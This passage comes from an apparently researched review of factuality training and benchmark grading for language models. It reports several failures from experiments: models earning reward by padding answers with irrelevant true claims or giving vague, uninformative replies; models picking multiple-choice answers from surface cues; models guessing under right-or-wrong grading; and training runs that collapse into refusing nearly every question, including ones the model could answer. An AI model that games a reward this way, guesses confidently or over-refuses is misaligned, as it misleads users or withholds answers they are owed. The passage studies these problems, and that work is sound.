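Some of the improvement is easy to see. The untrained model's answer about Bellevue Hospital in New York included an invented founder and exact founding date, and it listed the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine as one of the hospital's psychiatrists. The trained model's answer left out all of these claims but kept the description of the hospital's place in the history of psychiatric care.

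Whether the padded versions count as over-optimised depends on the target quality. They may well have improved if the target is the share of claims that are true, but the falling win rate suggests that they got worse if it is a true answer to the question asked. Nobody checked the answers by hand, because it would have cost about $4 each. The final evaluation also used VeriScore, although with different language models inside it, so a weakness common to both VeriScore setups would affect both the reward and the results.

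### An all-or-nothing reward

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) tested a VeriScore reward on Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba. The share of unsupported claims in long answers fell from 61.9% to 40.6%. But the score on AlpacaEval, where a language model judges answers to ordinary requests, also fell, from 54.7 to 42.2. The trained model wrote true but irrelevant statements, and others so general that they could hardly be wrong.

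Their alternative reward is 1 if a checker finds no contradiction between the answer and the retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise. Adding correct claims to an answer that contains an error therefore doesn't raise its reward. With this reward, the unsupported share fell further, to 37.5%, and the AlpacaEval score stayed nearly level at 53.9. In biographies, the average number of claims dropped from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct ones only fell from 8.8 to 8.6, so the model had mostly removed mistakes.

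When Chen, Asai and colleagues weakened the KL penalty, the model earned the reward by giving brief, uninformative answers, because an answer that says almost nothing contains no contradictions. A stronger penalty stopped this.

Rewarding only a judge's rating of overall quality doesn't solve the problem either. When Chen, Asai and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on a judge's ratings from 0 to 10, the share of unsupported content in long answers rose from 61.9% to 65.4%. In one example, correcting a factual error raised the rating by only 0.1. A judge can detect off-topic answers, but checking facts requires a separate method.

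### Five methods on one benchmark

Amatya, Setty and colleagues published the first independent reproduction of five factuality-training methods in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (October 2026). FLAME and FactAlign train on preference data that researchers collect before each round. KnowRL and FAITH use reinforcement learning with rewards designed for short questions. The fifth is Chen, Kulikov and colleagues' method, which Amatya and colleagues call FactGRPO.

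Amatya and colleagues first repeated each method in its original setting, and none reproduced in full. FLAME improved the accuracy of biographies, for example, but the claim that it did so without reducing helpfulness didn't hold up. A judge preferred its answers to those of a conventionally trained model 37.7% of the time, against the published 51.2%. The published FactAlign model scored 2.7 points above its starting point on a combined measure of precision and coverage, but a version they trained without the original's general-purpose data scored 2.6 points below its starting point.

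They then trained all five on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and gave them the same tests, including TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. The shares of wrong answers below follow from the reported accuracy and refusal rates.

| Model | TruthfulQA: right | Wrong | Declined | Biography precision | Supported claims per biography |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 41.6% | 47.6% | 10.8% | 35.1% | 12.0 |
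| FLAME | 42.4% | 46.8% | 10.8% | 33.8% | 10.6 |
| FactAlign | 43.5% | 45.4% | 11.1% | 34.3% | 11.7 |
| KnowRL | 40.3% | 47.3% | 12.4% | 28.1% | 11.3 |
| FactGRPO | 23.1% | 40.1% | 36.8% | 34.2% | 10.1 |
| FAITH | 17.0% | 80.1% | 2.9% | 37.4% | 0.4 |

No method gave a substantial improvement overall. On TruthfulQA, FAITH lost about 25 points of accuracy and FactGRPO about 18. FactGRPO lost accuracy even though it gave fewer wrong answers than the untrained model, because it declined to answer much more often. FAITH attempted nearly every question and got four in five wrong.

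Both of these losses appeared before reinforcement learning began, so they did not originate with the rewards. After the supervised stage, FactGRPO scored 23.6% and FAITH 16.5%. Supervised training had taught FAITH to give the short answers typical of quiz data, shortening its biographies from an average of 274 words to three. Its later reward did nothing to lengthen them, because it came from a model trained to accept any answer contained in the reference answer.

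Two gains on long answers were statistically significant, both after a filter removed irrelevant claims. FAITH's precision on biographies was 37.2%, against 28.3% for the untrained model, but its biographies contained less than one claim on average. FactGRPO gained 1.7 points on a measure that combines precision with coverage. An answer gets full marks for coverage once it has 20 supported claims, and the gain was no longer significant when that threshold was raised to 23.

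### How common is padding?

Amatya and colleagues found supported but irrelevant claims in 36% of FactGRPO's biographies. The most striking resemble the Leon Wildes answer. When asked about the garden designer Diego Suarez, the model wrote that it had no information about him, then explained that garden designers consider the soil and the climate. The precision term scored this answer 0.93 out of 1. When asked about Rangi Te Kanawa, a New Zealand textile conservator, the model wrongly described her as a singer, then gave facts about the soprano Kiri Te Kanawa.

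These examples come from a first run that accidentally left out the relevance term. A second run included it but behaved much the same, because the judge preferred the trained model's answer only about a third of the time and the term added 0.03 to the average reward.

The 36% figure doesn't show that the reward caused the padding. For each method that gave long answers, between 178 and 223 of 490 biographies contained such claims, and 36% is the bottom of that range. The untrained model padded too. The relevance filter removed about 1.4 supported claims per biography from its answers, compared with 1.1 from FactGRPO's. Amatya and colleagues showed that the reward rises with padding, but their short training run didn't noticeably increase padding on biographies. Better evidence that training encourages padding comes from Chen, Kulikov and colleagues' ablation, where win rates fell as factuality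 scores rose.

### A score can rise because a model refuses

KnowRL's reward gives 2 points for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for declining. If the model has probability p of being right, an attempt scores 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1 on average. Declining therefore scores higher whenever p is below two-thirds, as it nearly always is for obscure questions.

In four of Amatya and colleagues' training runs, the model ended up refusing at least 97% of questions. These runs either skipped a preliminary supervised stage or used ten times the learning rate in the KnowRL paper. In a run that followed the paper on both points, the model refused only 0.2% of questions, so the incentive to refuse doesn't always lead to widespread refusal.

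The released KnowRL model shows how misleading the resulting score can be. On 500 SimpleQA questions, its accuracy, which excludes refusals, rose from 2.0% to 5.7%, roughly reproducing the published improvement. But its refusal rate rose from 10.2% to 93.0%, and its correct answers fell from nine to two.

FactGRPO moved in the opposite direction on the 1,000 SimpleQA questions in the common benchmark. It declined 41.4% of them, compared with 81.2% for the untrained model. Its share of correct answers rose from 3.4% to 5.2%, and its share of wrong answers rose from 15.4% to 53.4%. Neither overall accuracy nor accuracy on attempted questions would show both changes.

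### The checker matters more than the method

VeriScore's results vary between runs and with the evidence it uses. When Amatya and colleagues ran it twice on the same answers, it extracted identical lists of claims less than half the time. Replacing web search with each person's Wikipedia article made a much larger difference, lowering the untrained model's precision on biographies from 35.1% to 14.0%. Wikipedia supported only two-fifths of the claims that web search had supported. The switch also moved FactGRPO from slightly below the untrained model to significantly above it.

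The choice of judge for short answers had a similar effect. Replacing GPT-4o with an open model, gpt-oss-120b, changed up to a third of the TruthfulQA grades and raised the untrained model's accuracy from 41.6% to 46.6%. The large losses for FactGRPO and FAITH remained under both judges, so those findings are fairly safe, but differences of two or three points between methods are too small to rely on.

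Two of the researchers also labelled 300 claims by hand. Where they agreed, 97% of the claims VeriScore had accepted had support in the evidence, but only 65% of those it had rejected lacked support. So VeriScore probably makes models look somewhat less accurate than they are. When the score is used as a reward, rejecting true claims discourages a model from including correct but hard-to-find facts. The researchers also agreed with only 55% of the automatic relevance filter's removals, so estimates of padding based on it are likely too high.

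### Do the two papers conflict?

The two studies conflict less than their headline results suggest. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues trained all of the model's weights. Amatya and colleagues trained small adapters, sets of added weights that leave the original ones unchanged, and ran 400 steps of reinforcement learning instead of about 3,700. Their average reward rose only from 0.704 in the first 80 steps to 0.718 in the last 80, so the run provides little evidence about what happens when training raises the reward a lot. Amatya and colleagues acknowledge this, and they predicted a small gain before they measured it. They also ran each method only once, on a single 8-billion-parameter model.

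The two papers disagree about the effect of the supervised stage, and the shortened reinforcement learning can't explain why. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues found that this stage alone raised precision on biographies from 25.9% to 36.5%. Amatya and colleagues used the released data for the same stage and found almost no change, from 35.1% to 35.3%. Their scores before training already differed by about nine points. The adapters or scoring details could explain the discrepancy, but neither paper establishes the cause.

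A third result comes from *Only Say What You Know* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026), which compares its own method with training several models on a VeriScore reward. On a combined score for precision and coverage, the VeriScore reward improved Llama-3.1-8B from 61.5 to 68.0 and Qwen3-14B from 67.5 to 69.2, while Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B each fell by less than a point. Researchers don't always tune a rival method as carefully as their own, so these results may understate how well a VeriScore reward can work.

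The Qwen3-8B result may not contradict the 21-point drop in unsupported claims that Chen, Asai and colleagues found for the same model. A combined score also penalises lost detail, so it could stay flat if answers became more precise but contained fewer facts. A VeriScore reward can probably make long answers more accurate, at least for some models. The 23-point gain in the main result still needs to be confirmed by an independent run at full scale, preferably with people checking a sample of the answers.

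### Passing a truth test without reading the questions

On a multiple-choice test, where a model chooses an answer instead of writing one, it can take a different shortcut and pick the right option from how the options look.

The multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA gives each question one correct answer and several wrong ones. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) reported that a simple decision tree could in theory score 79.6% on it without seeing the questions. The tree removes any option that implies another, since only one can be correct. For example, a question about the song "Puff the Magic Dragon" offers both "smoking weed" and "smoking marijuana", so neither can be the answer. The tree also picks the odd one out. A working version got about two-thirds of the questions right, far above chance.

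The benchmark's creators responded with a two-option version. In *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, Evans, Chua and Lin (2025) paired each correct answer with one wrong answer, trying to keep the two similar in length and format. They also argued that existing models hadn't been exploiting the old version much. If the extra options had been giving the answer away, models should have done better with more of them, but Evans and colleagues found nearly all did better with two. This is reassuring but fairly weak evidence, because a guess is right half the time with two options and at most a fifth of the time with five or six.

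A model can still often pick the correct answer in the new version without seeing the question. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on half of the answer pairs without the questions, and it picked the correct answer in 83% of the rest. Some of this accuracy may reflect real knowledge, since a reader can tell without the question that "No, water cannot be turned into wine" is more likely to be correct than its opposite.

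In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) used a simple statistical classifier to separate true answers from false ones without any factual knowledge. The classifier used only six features of each answer: whether it opens with a negation, how many negations it contains, how much it hedges, its word count, its average word length, and how varied its vocabulary is. It was 68.9% accurate, where chance is 50%. Negation contributed most to this accuracy. According to the project page, 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones.

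That is only partly an error in the benchmark, because TruthfulQA asks about misconceptions, and "No" is often the right way to start a reply to one. But a model tuned on these pairs could learn to say "No" more often instead of learning which claims are false.

Namjoo and colleagues tested this with 131 new pairs in which the false answers had the negations, hedging and extra length, and the true answers were bare statements. They trained classifiers to recognise true answers from the internal representations of nine language models. With Llama-3.2-3B's representations, a classifier trained on all 790 TruthfulQA pairs chose the true answer in only 26.7% of the new pairs, well below the 50% expected by chance. Training on 476 pairs selected to remove the six cues raised this to 45.0%. The classifiers for five of the nine models improved significantly.

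The six-feature classifier's score falls to 52.2% on the cleaned set, which still ranks 14 open models in much the same order as the full set. However, the cleaned set does not protect against cues outside those six. On another 131 pairs, written without controlling for style, none of the nine classifiers did significantly better or worse after training on the cleaned set. The cues seem to do the most harm when they point to the wrong answer, which will rarely show up in a test with the same bias as the training data.

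## Why does right-or-wrong grading teach a model to guess?

A model can raise its test score by guessing where it would otherwise have said "I don't know", even when the answer key is correct and the test has no cues to exploit. Declining to answer, or abstention, is never the best choice under right-or-wrong grading, the most common grading rule.

### When a guess pays

Suppose a correct answer scores 1 point, and errors and abstentions both score 0. A model with probability p of being right scores p on average if it answers and 0 if it abstains, so answering is better for its score whenever p is above zero. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives the example of a stranger's birthday. A random date has a 1-in-365 chance of being right, so guessing one has a higher expected score than abstaining.

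A penalty for errors changes the calculation. Choose a threshold t, the probability above which an answer is worth giving, and deduct t/(1 − t) points for each error. The average score from answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

which is positive only when p is greater than t. A threshold of 50% means a penalty of 1, a threshold of 75% means a penalty of 3, and a threshold of 90% means a penalty of 9. Plain accuracy has a threshold of zero, which is what Epoch AI's prompt in effect announced when it told models that errors carried no penalty.

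Models A and B in the table below are invented. Both can answer the same 40 of 100 questions without guessing, but A declines the other 60, while B guesses and gets 6 of them right. The other two models are from OpenAI, and their SimpleQA results are shown as percentages.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score with a penalty of 1 | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 0 | 60 | 40 | 57.1 |
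| B | 46 | 54 | 0 | −8 | 46.0 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22 | 26 | 52 | −4 | 29.7 |
| o4-mini | 24 | 75 | 1 | −51 | 24.1 |

B ranks above A on plain accuracy because its 6 lucky guesses add to its score and its 54 false answers don't lower it. B's guesses are right 10% of the time, so A scores higher at any threshold above 10%. The order of the two real models reverses at a threshold of only about 4%. Anyone who would rather hear "I don't know" than an answer with a 1-in-20 chance of being right should prefer gpt-5-thinking-mini, even though it ranks second on plain accuracy.

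SimpleQA's F-score discourages some guessing, but how much depends on the model. A guess raises F when its chance of being right is more than half of F. That threshold is about 29% for model A but only 12% for o4-mini, so the lower a model's F-score, the more it can gain by guessing.

### Do benchmarks keep models guessing?

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this incentive to guess helps explain why confident false answers have been so hard to eliminate. They asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

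The first part of their explanation concerns pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate a huge body of text. Some facts, such as the birthdays of little-known people, follow no pattern, so a model can't work out the ones it hasn't learned. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This result assumes that the model reproduces the statistics of its training text. A model that always said "I don't know" would make no errors, so Kalai and colleagues reject the common claim that hallucination is inevitable.

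Later training could teach a model to decline when it is unsure, but the benchmarks developers compete on don't reward this. Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks, including GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and SWE-bench, which tests software repairs. Nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a scale from 1 to 10, but under its marking guide an admission of ignorance may score lower than a fair answer that contains false statements.

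"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that more hallucination tests would not help much, because tests that reward caution would still be outnumbered by tests that punish it. It proposes adding a confidence threshold to the instructions of existing benchmarks, with a matching penalty for errors. Developers would then not have to guess how cautious to make their models, and a single model could do best at every threshold by adjusting when it answers. Some human exams, such as India's JEE, already announce a penalty for wrong answers.

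The mathematical argument about incentives is sound, but the claim about their effect on the industry has less support. Vempala, in a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, described the work he co-wrote as "entirely theoretical". The survey of ten benchmarks shows how they award points, but not how companies train their models or how much leaderboard positions influence those companies. OpenAI released gpt-5-thinking-mini even though it scored two points below o4-mini on plain accuracy, so it is possible to resist the pressure to guess.

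Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that right, wrong and "I don't know" are crude categories. A date that is off by a day gets the same penalty as an invented crime, and "sometime in autumn" may be the most useful honest answer to a question about a birthday. They would ideally match the penalty to the harm an error does, but that harm differs between users, so any threshold in a shared benchmark will be somewhat arbitrary. The most serious objection concerns using such a penalty to train models as well as test them.

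### What right-or-wrong rewards do in training

Several experiments have measured what happens to abstention when a right-or-wrong grade becomes the reward.

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four open models on about 40,000 competition maths problems. Every prompt told the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer, but every problem had an answer, so that reply never received a reward. They then tested the models on three sets of unanswerable questions, two in mathematics and one on general facts.

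Refusals fell for every model on every set. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, refused 30% of one set of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% after. In eight of the twelve combinations of model and set, the refusal rate ended at 1% or lower. In one problem, someone had written consecutive whole numbers on a blackboard and erased one, but the problem left out where the numbers started. A trained model assumed there were 18 numbers and calculated an answer from that.

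Shi and colleagues largely reversed the loss by replacing 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions and rewarding only refusals on those. Qwen2.5-7B's refusal rate on the factual set rose from 1% to 94%, even though all the training problems were mathematical. Accuracy usually fell by a few points. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct dropped from 90% to 85% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and from 57% to 50% on a harder competition set. When half the training problems were unanswerable, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on solvable problems fell from about 55% to 45%.

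The 94% figure warrants some caution because the experiment can't show whether the model also started refusing factual questions it could have answered. The factual set contains questions like "where are all aliens located?", and all the answerable tests were in mathematics. The reward was also imperfect, because only 87% of the rewritten problems passed a manual check.

A question without an answer is also different from a question whose answer the model doesn't know. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, tested the second kind by training two models on 19,200 examples from Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, abstention soon disappeared in both:

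| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, untrained | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% |
| After right-or-wrong training | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, untrained | 23.0% | 44.5% | 32.5% |
| After right-or-wrong training | 37.0% | 63.0% | 0.0% |

Training with a right-or-wrong reward eliminated abstention in both models. Llama had rarely declined to answer before training, and its errors fell because it got better at finding the right answer. Qwen had declined almost a third of the questions, and its errors rose by 18.5 points. Whether users get more false answers therefore depends on how often the model abstained before training.

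### Rewarding honest confidence

Another approach makes the model answer every question but also state how confident it is. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, ask for a confidence q between 0 and 1. Write Y = 1 for a correct answer and Y = 0 for a wrong one. The reward is

Y − (q − Y)²

The first term is the usual right-or-wrong reward. The second is the Brier score, a standard way to mark forecasts, which here gives the largest penalty when the model is certain and wrong. If an answer has probability p of being right, the model maximises its average reward by stating a confidence of p, which gives p². Since p² rises with p, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. For example, a model with a 30% chance of being right gets an average reward of 0.09 if it states 30%, but −0.27 if it states 90%.

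Damani and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require a model to combine facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from many questions so that the model would sometimes have good reason to be unsure. To measure calibration error, they grouped answers by stated confidence and averaged the gap between each group's confidence and the share of its answers that were right, so a perfectly calibrated model would have an error of 0.

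| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy on six other tests | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Confidence reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Right-or-wrong training reduced the calibration error on HotpotQA to 0.37, but not by lowering the model's stated confidence. At 63% accuracy, a model that stated 100% confidence in every answer would have the same error. The stated confidence also no longer helped to separate right answers from wrong ones. On the other tests, accuracy barely changed and calibration got worse.

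The confidence reward lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by less than a point and nearly eliminated the calibration error there. On unfamiliar tests, stated confidence was still off by 21 points on average. A separate model trained to judge the answers of the model graded right-or-wrong did almost as well, with calibration errors of 7 points on HotpotQA and 24 points on the unfamiliar tests, but running two large models takes a lot of compute.

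The relative weight of the correctness and Brier terms matters. With the Brier score alone, a model can get the highest score by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating zero confidence. If the Brier term has twice the weight of the correctness term, an honest attempt with probability p of being correct gets an average reward of 2p² − p. This is negative when p is between zero and one half, so on hard questions a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence still gets a higher reward, namely zero. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, call this confidence reward hacking and report that it can occur when training on ordinary datasets.

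Tan and colleagues also prove that averaging Kalai and colleagues' penalty rule over a range of thresholds gives a reward without this flaw. Damani and colleagues' reward is one such average, with a weight of 2(1 − t) on each threshold t, so lower thresholds count more. In effect, the model takes Kalai and colleagues' exam at every threshold at once and answers only at thresholds below its stated confidence.

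### Giving credit for "I don't know"

The all-or-nothing reward that Chen, Asai and colleagues used for long answers also applies to short ones. "I don't know" contradicts none of the retrieved documents, so it always gets the full reward, just as a correct answer does. With this reward alone, the model should learn to decline every question, so the KL penalty has to preserve the correct answers.

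After training, Qwen3-8B declined to answer 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a set of short factual questions. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 22.3% to 40.2%, and wrong answers fell from 71.2% of all questions to 26.8%. Correct answers also fell slightly, from about 20.4% of all questions to 18.0%, based on the reported figures. Training hadn't erased the answers, because when the model had to answer every question, its accuracy was 20.6%, compared with 20.2% before training.

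This seems a good trade for most users, who would see 44 fewer false answers per 100 questions and lose two to three correct ones. But the rise from 22.3% to 40.2% doesn't mean that the model knew more, because accuracy on attempted questions goes up whenever a model drops its least certain attempts. A model that answers only one question and gets it right scores 100%. The released KnowRL model's SimpleQA score rose because it dropped uncertain attempts, even though it gave fewer correct answers.

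### How a model can end up refusing everything

A common alternative gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for declining and −1 for an error. This is Kalai and colleagues' rule with a threshold of 50%, so a model that maximised its expected score would answer whenever it was more likely right than wrong. Gao, Huang and colleagues found that models often declined far more than such a model would. In one set of runs with small training batches, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct quickly came to decline every question.

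They blame the early stage of training. Training compares a group of responses to the same question, and many groups contain only wrong answers and refusals, so the refusals earn the highest reward. These groups far outnumber those that contain both a refusal and a correct answer, so the model learns to refuse before it learns to answer. Once it refuses every time, all the rewards in a group are equal and the model stops learning.

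Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, show why a KL penalty may not prevent this. Let s be the probability that the model answers a question, and let v be the adjustable number that sets it through s = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵛ). Write m for the average score from answering, v₀ for the starting value of v and β for the strength of the KL penalty. Training pushes v by an amount proportional to

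s(1 − s) × [m − β(v − v₀)]

If answering loses points on average, m is negative and v falls. The term with β should then pull v back towards its starting value, but s(1 − s) multiplies the whole bracket and shrinks to zero as s does. Once the model has almost stopped answering, neither the reward nor the penalty has much effect.

A neural network uses the same weights for every question, so lowering v for hard questions can also lower it for easy ones. If each question had its own v, this would do little harm, because v would fall only for questions the model should decline. The average reward can also be misleading during training, because it rises from below zero towards zero as the model stops answering.

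Che and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B with a mixture of easy and hard questions on which answering everything would lose points. Within ten training steps, the median probability of answering, measured on 500 of the easier questions, fell from essentially 100% to under 1% in all three runs. When they forced the model to answer these questions, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time. In a control run where they removed only the rewards from the hard questions, the median stayed at 100%.

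One run with a 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed within ten steps. The model answered almost nothing for about 6,000 steps, then recovered without intervention, at least on most of the questions. A developer who stopped training during that period would have had a model that rarely answered, even when it could have answered correctly.

This is a strong objection to using Kalai and colleagues' penalty directly as a reward, though not to using it in a benchmark. The objection doesn't mean that every such training run will collapse. Che and colleagues chose the mixture so that answering every question would lose points, used one family of models, and made the model choose between answering and refusing with its first word. They suggest that earlier successes with the same kind of reward used easier data or data that came with supporting documents. But it is fairly common for answering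 every question to lose points. On AA-Omniscience, a 2025 benchmark that deducts a point for each error, they calculate that at least 33 of the more than 36 leading models tested scored below zero, which is worse than they would have scored by refusing every question.

### When a bigger penalty makes no difference

Raising the penalty for errors may not make the model more cautious. Many training programs subtract the group's average reward from each reward, then divide by the standard deviation, which measures how much the rewards vary. Suppose a group of eight responses contains one error and seven refusals. After both steps, the error's reward is −2.65 whether the original penalty was 1 or 9, because the standard deviation grows in proportion to the penalty.

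Che and colleagues show that when answers are rare, this turns every penalty into a penalty of 1. For example, a penalty of 4.5 should make the model answer only when it is at least 82% likely to be right, but training rewards it for answering whenever that likelihood is above 50%.

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) found the same fault in an earlier attempt to apply Kalai and colleagues' stated thresholds. That method gave the model a different threshold in each training prompt and set the penalty to match, but the model behaved almost identically at every threshold. Most groups contained only one or two distinct rewards, so the division removed nearly all the information about the size of the penalty.

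### What the repairs cost

Che and colleagues address this by removing the option to refuse during training. The model answers every question and produces a confidence estimate, trained with a reward much like Damani and colleagues'. The developer sets a threshold only after training, and the system withholds answers whose confidence falls below it. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the share of easier questions that passed the threshold rose from 47% to about 80%. The system still withheld about a fifth of them, although the model could answer more than 90% correctly. In the only run with a 7-billion-parameter model, the share that passed reached 98%. The confidence estimates came from a small added component that reads the model's internal state, and Che and colleagues did not test whether confidence stated in words would work as well.

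KARL keeps refusal in training but gives it a point only when no response in a group is right. If at least one is right, the question counts as within the model's reach, and a refusal scores the same as an error. In the first stage, half the questions use this rule and the other half use a plain right-or-wrong reward, which gives the model time to improve its answers. The second stage uses the new rule throughout. When Gao, Huang and colleagues used only the right-or-wrong reward in the first stage, refusals disappeared and never returned, because the second stage had none left to reward.

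The results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Natural Questions show what each version costs. The last two columns follow from the reported percentages.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right among attempted | Score with a penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% | 41.2% | −16.6 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0.0% | 56.3% | 12.6 |
| Fixed penalty of 1 | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% | 75.2% | 23.4 |
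| KARL, first stage only | 50.6% | 31.4% | 18.0% | 61.7% | 19.2 |
| KARL, both stages | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% | 71.9% | 26.0 |

Gao, Huang and colleagues emphasise that KARL gives more correct answers than the untrained model and far fewer wrong ones. Compared with right-or-wrong training, however, KARL gives 13.6 fewer correct answers and 27 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions. The fixed-penalty version would rank first by accuracy on attempted questions, even though it gives the fewest correct answers in the table.

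Which version is best depends on how much an error matters. By the penalty formula, right-or-wrong training beats the full KARL method at thresholds below about 34%, and fixed-penalty training beats KARL above 60%. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, fixed-penalty training beats KARL above 43%. For that model, Gao, Huang and colleagues' own reliability score puts KARL ahead of the fixed-penalty version by 51.3 to 26.0, but scoring with a penalty of 1 puts the fixed-penalty version ahead by 6.8 to 2.1. A score meant to balance accuracy against caution is therefore also a proxy, and a developer who tunes on it accepts how heavily it weights errors.

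In He, He and colleagues' method, the user makes that choice by stating a target accuracy in the prompt. They stop dividing by the standard deviation, so the size of the penalty has an effect again. However, the penalty grows without limit as the target approaches 100%, which can destabilise training. To control this, they multiply all three rewards for a target t by (1 − t)ᵇ and raise b gradually from 0 to 1 during training. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change when answering has a higher expected reward than not answering.

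Raising the target accuracy for Qwen3-4B-Base from 10% to 90% increased abstention from about 19% to 49%, averaged over eight benchmarks. Accuracy on attempted questions rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% target. These averages imply that correct answers fell from roughly 55 to 41 per 100 questions.

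## What happens when the answer key goes out of date?

An answer key that is correct when a benchmark comes out can reward false answers a few years later. SelfAware, a 2023 test of whether models recognise what they don't know, includes the question of which country has the most people. Its key lists China, but India now has the most, so a model that answers correctly loses the point. This growing mismatch between a fixed key and the present facts is called benchmark ageing. Penalties for errors make the problem worse, because a grader that deducts three points for a false answer also deducts them for a true answer missing from the key.

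### Measuring the mismatch

The questions at risk are time-sensitive ones, which have a checkable answer that can change. Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, looked for them in five popular benchmarks and compared the keys with facts that a search program had collected by 19 July 2025. They also put the questions to eight language models and calculated three measures, all over the time-sensitive questions only:

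dataset drift score = share where the key differs from the current answer

evaluation misleading rate = share where the model gives the current answer but the key has another

temporal alignment gap = accuracy against present facts − accuracy against the key

The drift score depends only on the benchmark, while the misleading rate and the gap also depend on the model. An answer that matches both the key and the present facts adds equally to both accuracies, so it cancels out of the gap. The gap is therefore the misleading rate minus the share of outdated answers that earn a point.

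The gap between the two scores can therefore be zero even when many of the benchmark's answers are out of date. Llama-3-8B scored 28.7% on TriviaQA's time-sensitive questions whether it was graded against the original answer key or against current answers. Under the original key, the model lost credit for current answers on 11.2% of the questions and gained credit for outdated answers on another 11.2%.

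| Benchmark | Released | Questions | Time-sensitive | Outdated, among time-sensitive | Outdated, among all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (quiz questions) | 2017 | 11,313 | 2.22% | 37.05% | 0.8% |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 2019 | 3,270 | 13.76% | 63.78% | 8.8% |
| Natural Questions (search queries) | 2019 | 7,830 | 10.19% | 24.19% | 2.5% |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 2022 | 817 | 19.58% | 36.88% | 7.2% |
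| SelfAware | 2023 | 2,475 | 11.15% | 28.26% | 3.2% |

Jiang and colleagues report that between 24.19% and 63.78% of time-sensitive questions had outdated keys. The last column multiplies the two before it to give the share of all questions with outdated keys, which is below 9% for every benchmark and below 1% for TriviaQA.

The two extreme drift scores also conflict with the rest of the results. Where the key and the present facts differ, one answer can't match both. GPT-4o-mini matched the present facts on 77.8% of BoolQ's time-sensitive questions and the key on 73.3%. Those shares add to 151.1%, so at least 51.1% of its answers matched both, and at most 48.9% of the key's answers to these questions can be outdated. Because BoolQ's answers are only yes or no, the other measures narrow that share to between 26% and 30%, depending on which model's results go into the calculation.

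The reported share of outdated answers in the Natural Questions key is too low. GPT-4o-mini gave current answers that were marked wrong on 24.1% of the time-sensitive questions and outdated answers that were marked right on 11.0%. Both can happen only where the key is outdated, so the true share must be at least 35%. The two suspect figures exactly match Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy against present facts on the same two benchmarks, which suggests a copying error. The other three drift scores agree with the remaining results to within about a point.

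So a quarter or more of the changeable answers still seem to have gone out of date, but BoolQ no longer stands out. There is also no clear pattern by age, since TruthfulQA has almost the same drift score as TriviaQA, which is five years older.

### An old key can pick the wrong model

An outdated answer key tends to lower scores most for models with the most current knowledge, because a model can lose a point for a current answer only if it has learned that answer. On the time-sensitive questions in Natural Questions, GPT-4o-mini beat Llama-3.1-8B by 14.3 points when graded against current facts, but by only 1.4 points when graded against the benchmark's key.

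An outdated answer key can reverse the ranking of two models. On BoolQ's 450 time-sensitive questions, Llama-3.1-8B beat Qwen2.5-14B by 70.0% to 59.1% when scored against the key, but Qwen2.5-14B led by 63.8% to 57.6% when scored against current facts. A developer who relied on the key for these questions would choose the model with more false answers, although the other 86% of BoolQ might still put Qwen2.5-14B ahead overall.

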